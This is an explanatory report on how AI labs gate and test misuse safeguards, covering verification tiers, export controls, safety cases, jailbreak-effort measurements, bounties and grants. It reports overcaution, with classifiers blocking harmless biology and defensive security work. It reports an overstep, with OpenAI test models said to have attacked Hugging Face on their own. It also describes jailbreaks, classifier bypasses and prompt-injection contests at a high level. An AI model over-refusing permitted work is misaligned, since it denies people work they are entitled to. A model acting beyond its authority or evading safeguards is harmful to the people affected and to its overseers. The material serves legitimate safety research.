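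Project Glasswing began with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The 150 organizations that Anthropic added on 2 June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too. Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the trade publication IDM.

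When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It said it had not yet built such safeguards and, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable's safeguards were strong but far from precise, and some biologists soon found that it redirected their harmless questions.

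Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos and initially gave it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic has sold each later version in the same two forms. This lets the company release a model widely without first deciding that all its abilities are safe for everyone.

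For many users the difference is small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a set of scientific computing tasks and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervene. The loss in a single science, such as virology, can be much larger than the average across many sciences.

Security professionals can apply to use Anthropic's models with fewer restrictions through its Cyber Verification Program. The program offered a single level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the conditions.

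| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
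| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm basic account security. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, has to show that the company has a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also has to provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

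Some activities are forbidden at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block work their tier allows.

The programme has made Mythos-class models available to far more people. In April, only a few dozen organisations had access. Now an independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can apply for Defense Access and expect an answer in two days.

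Anthropic also gives people some of the benefit of Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Since August, business customers have been able to use the model in Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Companies with Defense Access can apply to build similar products, provided their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. The customer's identity matters less with these products because they restrict what anyone can ask the model to do.

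### Biology and Google

Biologists have a separate scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets vetted researchers use Mythos 5.2 with fewer biology restrictions. The consultancy IntuitionLabs described the programme as invitation-only in September 2026, but Anthropic now tells researchers they can apply. Approval for security work doesn't count towards biology, since the Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards.

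Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported in June that researchers had objected from the start to Fable 5 passing biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Anthropic offered possible exemptions to projects in a rare-disease research programme if its classifiers interfered with their work. This helps the projects Anthropic selects, but scientists can't plan a year's work around an exemption they might not get.

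Labs have some reason to approve biologists more slowly than security staff, because a company can often restore its computers after an attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread. Slower approval would also hold back medical research.

Google took part in Glasswing and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Customers there who want reduced cyber safeguards must link their Google project to Anthropic's verification system, accept an additional safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. For Google's own models, the usage policy contains only general exceptions and no procedure for claiming them.

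### What verification costs legitimate users

The angriest complaints come from people who were trying to protect their own systems. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to find security problems in a product he was working on. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped it from continuing. He read the conditions for an exemption and objected to the wait, the request for a passport, the loss of data privacy and the possibility that Anthropic would still turn him down. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it.

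Anthropic tells developers that they can review code and patch known issues without an exemption, so by its own account he shouldn't have needed one. A verification programme is a poor remedy for this kind of false positive because it makes the user do paperwork to correct the classifier's mistake. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models, so his being blocked isn't unusual.

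Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is a short wait for a planned project but a long one for a company under attack. Red Team applicants wait at least two weeks, although those who qualify for Defense Access can use it in the meantime. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Applicants also have to submit identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which users photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. The check usually takes less than five minutes. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to consider an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems or use them to train models.

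However, ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic's help page did not disclose how long Persona keeps the data. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows it to create and store a template of a user's facial geometry, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*. If hackers stole the template, the user couldn't change it as they could a password.

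For businesses, the loss of confidential data may matter more. A security team's conversations can include a list of its employer's unfixed security flaws, which would be very useful to a thief. Anthropic initially excluded organisations with zero data retention from its Cyber Verification Program, as its *Cyber Use Case* application form shows. Anthropic now admits those with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models and lets them keep zero data retention for internal work. Everyone else must let Anthropic retain their data.

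Small firms and independent researchers face the highest barriers. Individuals can't get Red Team Access at all, so someone who works alone testing clients' systems is limited to defensive work. To qualify, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation or a similar credential must have been registered for at least a year, have at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a reference or redacted report from the past year. It then needs further approval to use Claude for its clients, even though its whole business is client work. Large companies can meet these conditions with documents they already have.

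The rules have a purpose, because a criminal can register a company in an afternoon, but they also keep out honest newcomers.

It is hard to tell how often the schemes turn people away, because neither company's help pages give the number of applications or the share approved. The closest information is OpenAI's April plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, which doesn't show how many applicants OpenAI rejected or how many of those were legitimate.

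The engineer's last complaint is that criminals don't ask for approval and can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access, it expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available, and it wanted defenders to have its best tools first. Such a lead may last several months. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports a 2026 finding that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

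A lead of a few months is useful only if defenders get access quickly. Each week a legitimate team waits for approval uses up some of that lead, so slow vetting weakens the main justification for the tiers.

Verification also can't prevent harm that the user didn't intend. Fortune reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face on their own. A model with fewer safeguards could do something similar while working for a verified customer. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and advises Daybreak customers to isolate the model from sensitive systems and to have software review its riskier actions before they happen.

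### The US government as gatekeeper

In June 2026, the US government briefly overrode Anthropic's decision about who could use two of its models. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, and covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* explains that Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign nationals at login, so it switched off both models for all customers. A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to do so, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.

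eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* reported that the order cited national security without giving details. The bypass that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5's cyber safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws it had revealed were minor and already known, and that such a discovery didn't justify recalling a product. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government published too little for outsiders to judge whether it knew of a greater danger.

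Nationality is also a crude test of who will misuse a model. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a foreign engineer who worked on Anthropic's safeguards.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a stricter cyber classifier Anthropic had trained in response. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more cautiously, starting with a set of government-approved American organisations.

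OpenAI faced a milder intervention. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that US officials asked the company to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

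## How well do the safeguards hold together under testing?

Before releasing a capable model, a lab has to decide whether its refusals, classifiers, monitoring, bans and access rules are good enough together. The most detailed published decisions have four parts. A capability threshold determines which models need strong safeguards, and a threat model describes who might misuse those models and how. The lab then sets a standard for the safeguards and writes an argument that they meet it.

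### When does a model need stronger safeguards?

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists capability thresholds for three kinds of risk: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Cyberattacks come under a separate framework.

Under the definition used in May 2025, a model crossed the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because nobody can test that directly, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet but no access to Claude, while others had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

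Anthropic gave the results in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026. The internet group scored 25%, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had set the threshold at 2.8 times the internet group's score. The Opus 4 group's score was about 2.5 times as high, but its margin of error of 13 percentage points extended past the threshold. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4, and it kept the ordinary ones on Sonnet 4.

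The trial is weak evidence about the real danger, because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. All the participants made critical mistakes, and experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. Requiring safeguards whenever the danger can't be ruled out is a reasonable response to such weak evidence. OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it slowed Astra's release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

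Tests also stop being useful once models do too well on them. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of the unreleased Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements.

### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an early example of a full written argument. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the stricter protections it introduced with Opus 4. Anthropic's policy required them to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model.

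That phrase doesn't specify how much robustness is enough, and Anthropic declined to set a number, arguing that nobody could base an estimate of the risk on solid real-world statistics. It interpreted the standard as a duty to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone create and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It counted only harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools available in 2023. Anthropic, which both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it, acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible, for example one that also covered unlikely routes.

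Anthropic assumes in its threat model that a person without expertise would need weeks or months of guidance and would ask dozens of questions. Such a person would need a jailbreak that works on most questions in the field without making the model's answers much worse, which Anthropic calls a "highly effective universal jailbreak". Anthropic conceded that somebody might instead get a useful plan in one short session and carry it out without further help, and it was less sure of its protection in that case.

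Opus 4's safeguards included trained refusals, live classifiers, offline monitoring, and vetting for customers who needed an exemption. Anthropic also rewarded outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, hired companies to search black markets for them, and prepared ways to fix them quickly.

The main evidence on attackers' effort came from the four people who beat the public challenge of February 2025. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Even after answering seven of the eight questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last one. A jailbreak that Anthropic counted as universal still took work to apply to a new question.

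But the challenge tested earlier classifiers, not the ones that protected Opus 4. Anthropic warned that the production classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so they might be easier to beat. Anthropic also tested the release candidates, mostly with automated attacks. The new system blocked 98.3% of a set of previously successful jailbreaks, compared with 93.1% for an earlier version that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

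To test how well it could repair the classifiers, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks into an older half and a newer half. It then had language models write variations on the older attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took less than an hour and testing it took one or two more, though putting it into service could take days. The repair also raised wrongful blocks on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

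The argument then considers seven ways an attacker might get sustained help:

- using a publicly known jailbreak
- discovering a jailbreak alone
- buying one
- exploiting a trusted customer's exemption
- stealing the model
- using a copy that someone else has stolen
- asking only harmless-looking questions

Anthropic thought the first was the most likely. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which could mean as many as 36 to 73 days a year. This is reassuring only if attackers need help over a long period, because someone who could ask all their questions in an afternoon would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak was available.

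### How the argument held up in 2026

The 2025 report made a forecast that later evidence could contradict, which is an unusual strength. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak of its stronger safeguards. Investigators it hired hadn't found any in private spaces either, though they might not have gained access to the right ones. The forecast therefore looked somewhat pessimistic.

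Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks that outside testers had found privately. It had also given offline monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't "actionable enough", which weakened one layer in the original argument.

According to the February report, one large life-sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from the classifiers, and a few hundred others had exemptions. Government users with security clearances could use Claude on isolated networks without classifiers. Anthropic thought it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit an exemption. It rated the overall risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe with known kinds of biological or chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible".

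The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, corrected the rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. Anthropic had discovered the setting that turned off its biology filters and logging for contractors. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access over eleven months, and that many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these firms.

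In a footnote to the original argument, Anthropic said it would treat any period when its classifiers were down as somewhat worse than one when universal jailbreaks were available, and that it expected such outages to be rare. On the contractors' platforms, the classifiers had been off since Anthropic first deployed them.

The mistake seems to have weakened the argument more than it caused real-world harm. Anthropic had assessed the safeguards carefully but overlooked a place where they weren't running. It regularly sends identical test prompts through its own service and those of Amazon and Google to check that all three block the same content. That check couldn't reveal a gap on platforms that the February report hadn't considered. Anthropic now thinks other similar gaps are more likely than it had believed.

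The August report also changed a separate threshold, for weapons more dangerous than any that exist. A model used to cross it if it could "significantly help" the people who might develop such weapons. It now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic believes its models don't meet the new threshold but may already give these people significant uplift. That means the models might well have met the old threshold.

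In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi (2026) objects to such revisions. He accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax a rule, but he wants them to respect a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because otherwise the threshold isn't a commitment. In Anthropic's defence, a threshold written before anyone knows how to measure the danger may be badly drawn, but a company about to cross a threshold is poorly placed to judge whether it was.

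### How much do extra layers add?

The benefit of layered safeguards depends heavily on whether they fail together. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, one attempt in a thousand gets through all three.

Now suppose that 2% of attempts exploit a weakness that all three layers share, so all of those attempts succeed. If each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall, it misses about 8.2% of the others, and about 0.05% of all attempts get past the three layers through separate failures. In total, about 2.05% of attempts succeed, some 20 times as many as before, even though each layer still misses 10% when tested alone.

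The difference grows more serious when an attacker can keep trying.

| | Independent failures | 2% of attempts exploit a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| At least one success in 50 attempts | 5% | 65% |
| At least one success if a ban follows the fifth attempt | 0.5% | 10% |

In this example, a ban reduces the attacker's chance of success as much as a considerable improvement in the classifiers would. But the figures depend on each attempt having the same chance of success, the provider noticing all five attempts and the banned person never coming back. Someone who can open ten accounts gets all 50 attempts. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so their later attempts are likely to be better.

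The attacker in Anthropic's threat model needs dozens of answers. If each attempt has a 2.05% chance of success, getting 30 answers would take nearly 1,500 attempts on average, and the provider would have many chances to notice. Labs worry more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated bad answers because an attacker with a universal jailbreak does most of the hard work once and then reuses the method.

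Some evidence suggests that weaknesses overlap. Anthropic found that many of the universal jailbreaks reported to it exploited related flaws, which it considered somewhat reassuring because fixing a known jailbreak might also stop unreported ones. In 2025, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, found that layered defences can be much weaker than ordinary tests suggest when an attacker targets the whole system. It advised developers not to let users find out which layer had blocked them.

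### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The best outside evidence on whole systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested safeguards with most of the leading labs. The institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for certain kinds of harmful request, the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

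Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave more detail in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). According to its summary, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

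More capable models were not reliably safer. Capability test scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to the engineering work companies put into safeguards. A lab can therefore lead on capability and still fall behind on safeguards.

The only comparable figure from 2026 is for hacking, a different kind of misuse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This is close to the highest figure from 2025, but it doesn't show that progress had stopped, because the model and the subject had both changed. It is far longer than the 10 minutes it had typically taken to get content outside biology. This may mean that OpenAI had extended strong protection to hacking, but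 one test of one model isn't enough to be sure.

Experts need six hours to find a jailbreak, which is a short time for a determined criminal, but most people who would misuse a model aren't experts in jailbreaks. A novice might never find one, but may need only minutes to use one that someone else has published. The protection therefore depends on who finds a jailbreak first and whether the developer fixes it before it spreads.

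Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that American and British government testers found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve its defences. In Zvi's reading of the Risk Report, the British testers seemed by August 2026 to be finding new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other channels. He adds that they are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible. If so, the number of jailbreaks that a company finds through its own programmes is a poor measure of how many exist.

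The number of jailbreaks found is also a poor measure of danger. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that jailbreaks should be expected and that the response to each should depend on how much risk it creates. When Anthropic brought the model back, it said it had drafted a severity scale with its Glasswing partners.

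### Turning hours of effort into an estimate of risk

To decide whether to release a model, a lab needs to know more than that a jailbreak takes seven hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make that decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns an imaginary company whose chatbot could help novices cause large-scale harm, and it uses test results to estimate how much risk the chatbot adds.

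The company begins with a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to know. Red team members try to get answers, and the company records how many requests each person has gotten answered after each hour of work. When someone would have lost their account, the company tells them and adds time to their score instead of banning them, which would interrupt the test. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

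The company then estimates the risk in three situations: with no chatbot, with an unprotected one and with a protected one. The formula is the same each time:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage a successful one would do. The probability that an attempt succeeds after time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. The chatbot's added risk is the result with the protected chatbot minus the result with no chatbot.

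In this calculation, safeguards add to the time a novice needs. Without safeguards, a novice who makes *Q* requests a day takes *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes *E*(*r*) days, the novice needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that ten people a year make an attempt, and that anyone who persists to the end has a 10% chance of success. With an unprotected chatbot, each person needs 100 answers and can get five a day, so the work takes 20 days. Safeguards add 40 days. Without any chatbot, the work takes 200 days.

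| | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 200 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Unprotected chatbot | 20 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Protected chatbot | 60 | 20% | 0.20 |

The unprotected chatbot adds 0.55 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.15, so the safeguards remove about 73% of the added risk. If there were five attempts a year instead of ten, both figures would halve, but the safeguards would still remove the same share. That share depends more on the estimate of people's patience. If half of them would persist for 60 days, instead of a fifth, the safeguards would remove only 18%.

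Clymer and colleagues would measure some of these inputs and ask experts for the rest.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade refusals and classifiers | Red-team tests |
| Time lost to bans | Separate tests, plus expert judgement about illegal methods that testers can't try |
| How much an unprotected chatbot helps | Expert estimates based on capability tests |
| Number of attempts, damage, people's patience, and chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |

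The most important guesses concern rare events, for which there is little data. For example, Anthropic's August report, as Zvi summarises it, gives a 1% to 10% chance that a given group tries to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that it succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. The product of the three highest figures is 400 times the product of the three lowest. Zvi thinks several of these figures are too low.

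Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally better than having no model. Its main advantage is that the guesses are visible, so a critic can change the estimate of people's patience and see how the result changes. That isn't possible when a company simply calls the risk "very low". The weakness is that a precise result may look better founded than it is. Companies can allow for uncertainty by choosing pessimistic inputs, but if they do so everywhere, they will get false alarms and hold back products that are safe enough.

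The safety case also covers what happens after release. The researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because novices needed time to complete their projects. A company that kept a promise to respond within one month would therefore act in time, and it could restrict access to the chatbot if it couldn't repair the safeguards by then.

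This reasoning suits biological weapons better than most other misuse. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or when there are many ways to cause it. Much hacking and fraud fits that description. For example, a thief who needs only one working program can finish long before a monthly review.

### What the tests leave out

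Real attackers may be more patient than testers. Expert tests often end after a few hours because the experts have succeeded. A criminal group could work for months, buy a method from someone else or wait for a new model with a new flaw. In the safety case, the red team can search for months and buy jailbreaks on the black market, to better match what an attacker could do. But testers can also have an easier time, since they don't have to worry about bans or the police. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

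A test result also applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them more robust or cheaper to run. It generally invited outsiders to attack a significantly changed version before using it. That is good practice for the classifiers, but a safeguard can also weaken because of decisions elsewhere in the company, such as giving more customers exemptions or launching a product that handles requests differently. In 2025, Anthropic promised to review its whole argument at least once a year and to take corrective action within 30 days of learning of an important change, but that deadline doesn't help with changes nobody has noticed.

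Companies also choose most of the testers and decide what they may attack. In the bug bounty described in the February report, Anthropic approved the participants, had them sign confidentiality agreements and gave them eight biological questions. It could watch their attempts and train its classifiers on them. This produces useful results safely, but it tests whether people can get through the classifiers, not whether they can avoid them altogether.

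In April 2026, a few contractors bypassed the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The Next Web reports that they exploited a flaw at outside data-labelling firms to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without those classifiers. Anthropic learned of it from an outsider's tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Zvi says that if he heard someone had beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route where the classifiers weren't running.

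An independent auditor could look for such routes and check the company's argument as well as its software. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can order an outside review of the Risk Reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

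## How do labs pay for research into misuse?

Labs do much of their research into misuse with their own staff. They also support outside researchers with contracts, prizes, grants and free use of their models.

### Staff and hired testers

Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the usage policy, builds detection tools and investigates offenders. Its Frontier Red Team studies how people could misuse new models, and published the technical account of how Claude Mythos Preview finds and reproduces software flaws. OpenAI has preparedness staff who test models for dangerous abilities and investigators who trace suspicious accounts. Google also has threat analysts. Anthropic describes its teams' work in its Transparency Hub but doesn't give their budgets.

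Anthropic also commissions specialists in particular harms. The Middlebury Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, for example, has helped it check how its models handle extremist material. An outside vendor searches public sources for signs that people are abusing Anthropic's products.

Labs also pay other contractors to attack their models. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh start-up, tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In its private tests, vetted testers under confidentiality agreements attack a lab's models, sometimes with the guardrails removed. Gray Swan also runs public contests. The largest began in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack AI agents with prompt injections hidden in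 places like web pages and forum posts.

This work has become harder to staff. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If several labs rely on the same small group, they may all miss the same weaknesses.

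### Prizes for broken safeguards

A bounty pays only for success, so it can buy many hours of work cheaply. For its public challenge in February 2025, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels, and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a universal jailbreak. Four teams received $55,000 in all, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. The other participants were unpaid. Together, the participants who got past at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours, so Anthropic paid about $15 per hour of their work.

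Anthropic next offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its current bounty, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of biological questions. Accepted participants get free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced product. Anthropic alone decides the payment, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

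OpenAI's biology prizes have followed a similar course. In the round for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize at $25,000 but cut the questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. It didn't announce at the time whether anyone had won an earlier round.

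*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI offers base rewards of up to $30,000 for a critical conventional software flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. OpenAI therefore pays more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical flaws, but less than for the most serious ones. Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had rewarded reports of 409 security flaws in about three years. Neither lab's biology bounty page gives a similar count for jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell from these pages how much the labs have paid for them.

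The biology prizes test whether someone can get past refusals and classifiers, but not whether a banned user can come back. OpenAI (2026) covers some of that gap with a public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March. It accepts reports of prompt injections that work at least half the time, and of ways to evade a suspension or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to its private programmes.

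Rewarding reports of jailbreaks that enable hacking is harder because there is no fixed list of questions to answer. Anthropic accepts such reports for Fable 5 through HackerOne and has drafted a severity scale to rank them. Anthropic rates each jailbreak from 0 to 4 by combining four measures: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone else could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other measures.

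Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find it before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. It would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A shared scale could make rewards more predictable, but a researcher who disputes a score has little recourse if the company that pays the reward also assigns the score.

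### Grants in cash and in credits

Grants suit work that has no single moment of success, such as designing a test or running a trial with human participants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pool some of their grant money in the AI Safety Fund, along with philanthropists such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund's total at more than $10 million since October 2023.

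Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that had together received more than $5 million, or about $450,000 each on average. Judging by their titles, seven or eight of the projects deal with misuse. For example, SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Nemesys Insights is studying how much AI helps people working with industrial control systems. Others address different risks, such as AI agents that scheme against their users. The announcement doesn't include results.

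The labs give more to organisations that protect the likely targets of misuse. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source software security from seven donors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Google DeepMind. Anthropic donated another $4 million alongside Project Glasswing. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of this was for two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million was for the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains widely used free software. The Apache Software Foundation has confirmed its share and plans to spend it on infrastructure such as build systems and security processes.

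The largest sums are credits, which let the recipient use a company's models without paying. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* promises up to $100 million in credits, and in August 2026 Anthropic added a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, also entirely in credits, for organisations that secure open-source software. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first four recipients (Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits) but does not give the amount each received. OpenAI's grant programme had started with $1 million, which the company planned to hand out in steps of $10,000, partly as credits and partly as direct funding.

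| Programme | Amount | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 public challenge | $55,000 | Cash | Paid to four teams |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Up to $35,000 per universal jailbreak | Cash | On offer |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Cash | On offer |
| Gray Swan's October 2026 contest | $300,000 | Cash | Prize fund announced |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Cash | More than $5 million paid to the latest 11 grantees |
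| Linux Foundation grants | $12.5 million | Cash | Announced |
| Glasswing donations | $4 million | Cash | Paid, according to Anthropic |
| Glasswing credits | Up to $100 million | Credits | Pledged |
| Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | Credits | Pledged |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity grants | $10 million | Credits | Pledged; first recipients named |

The credits in the table total $145 million, and the cash totals roughly $27 million. Of the cash, $16.5 million is for open-source security. The remainder, a little over $10 million, pays for both research into how people misuse AI and work on other risks.

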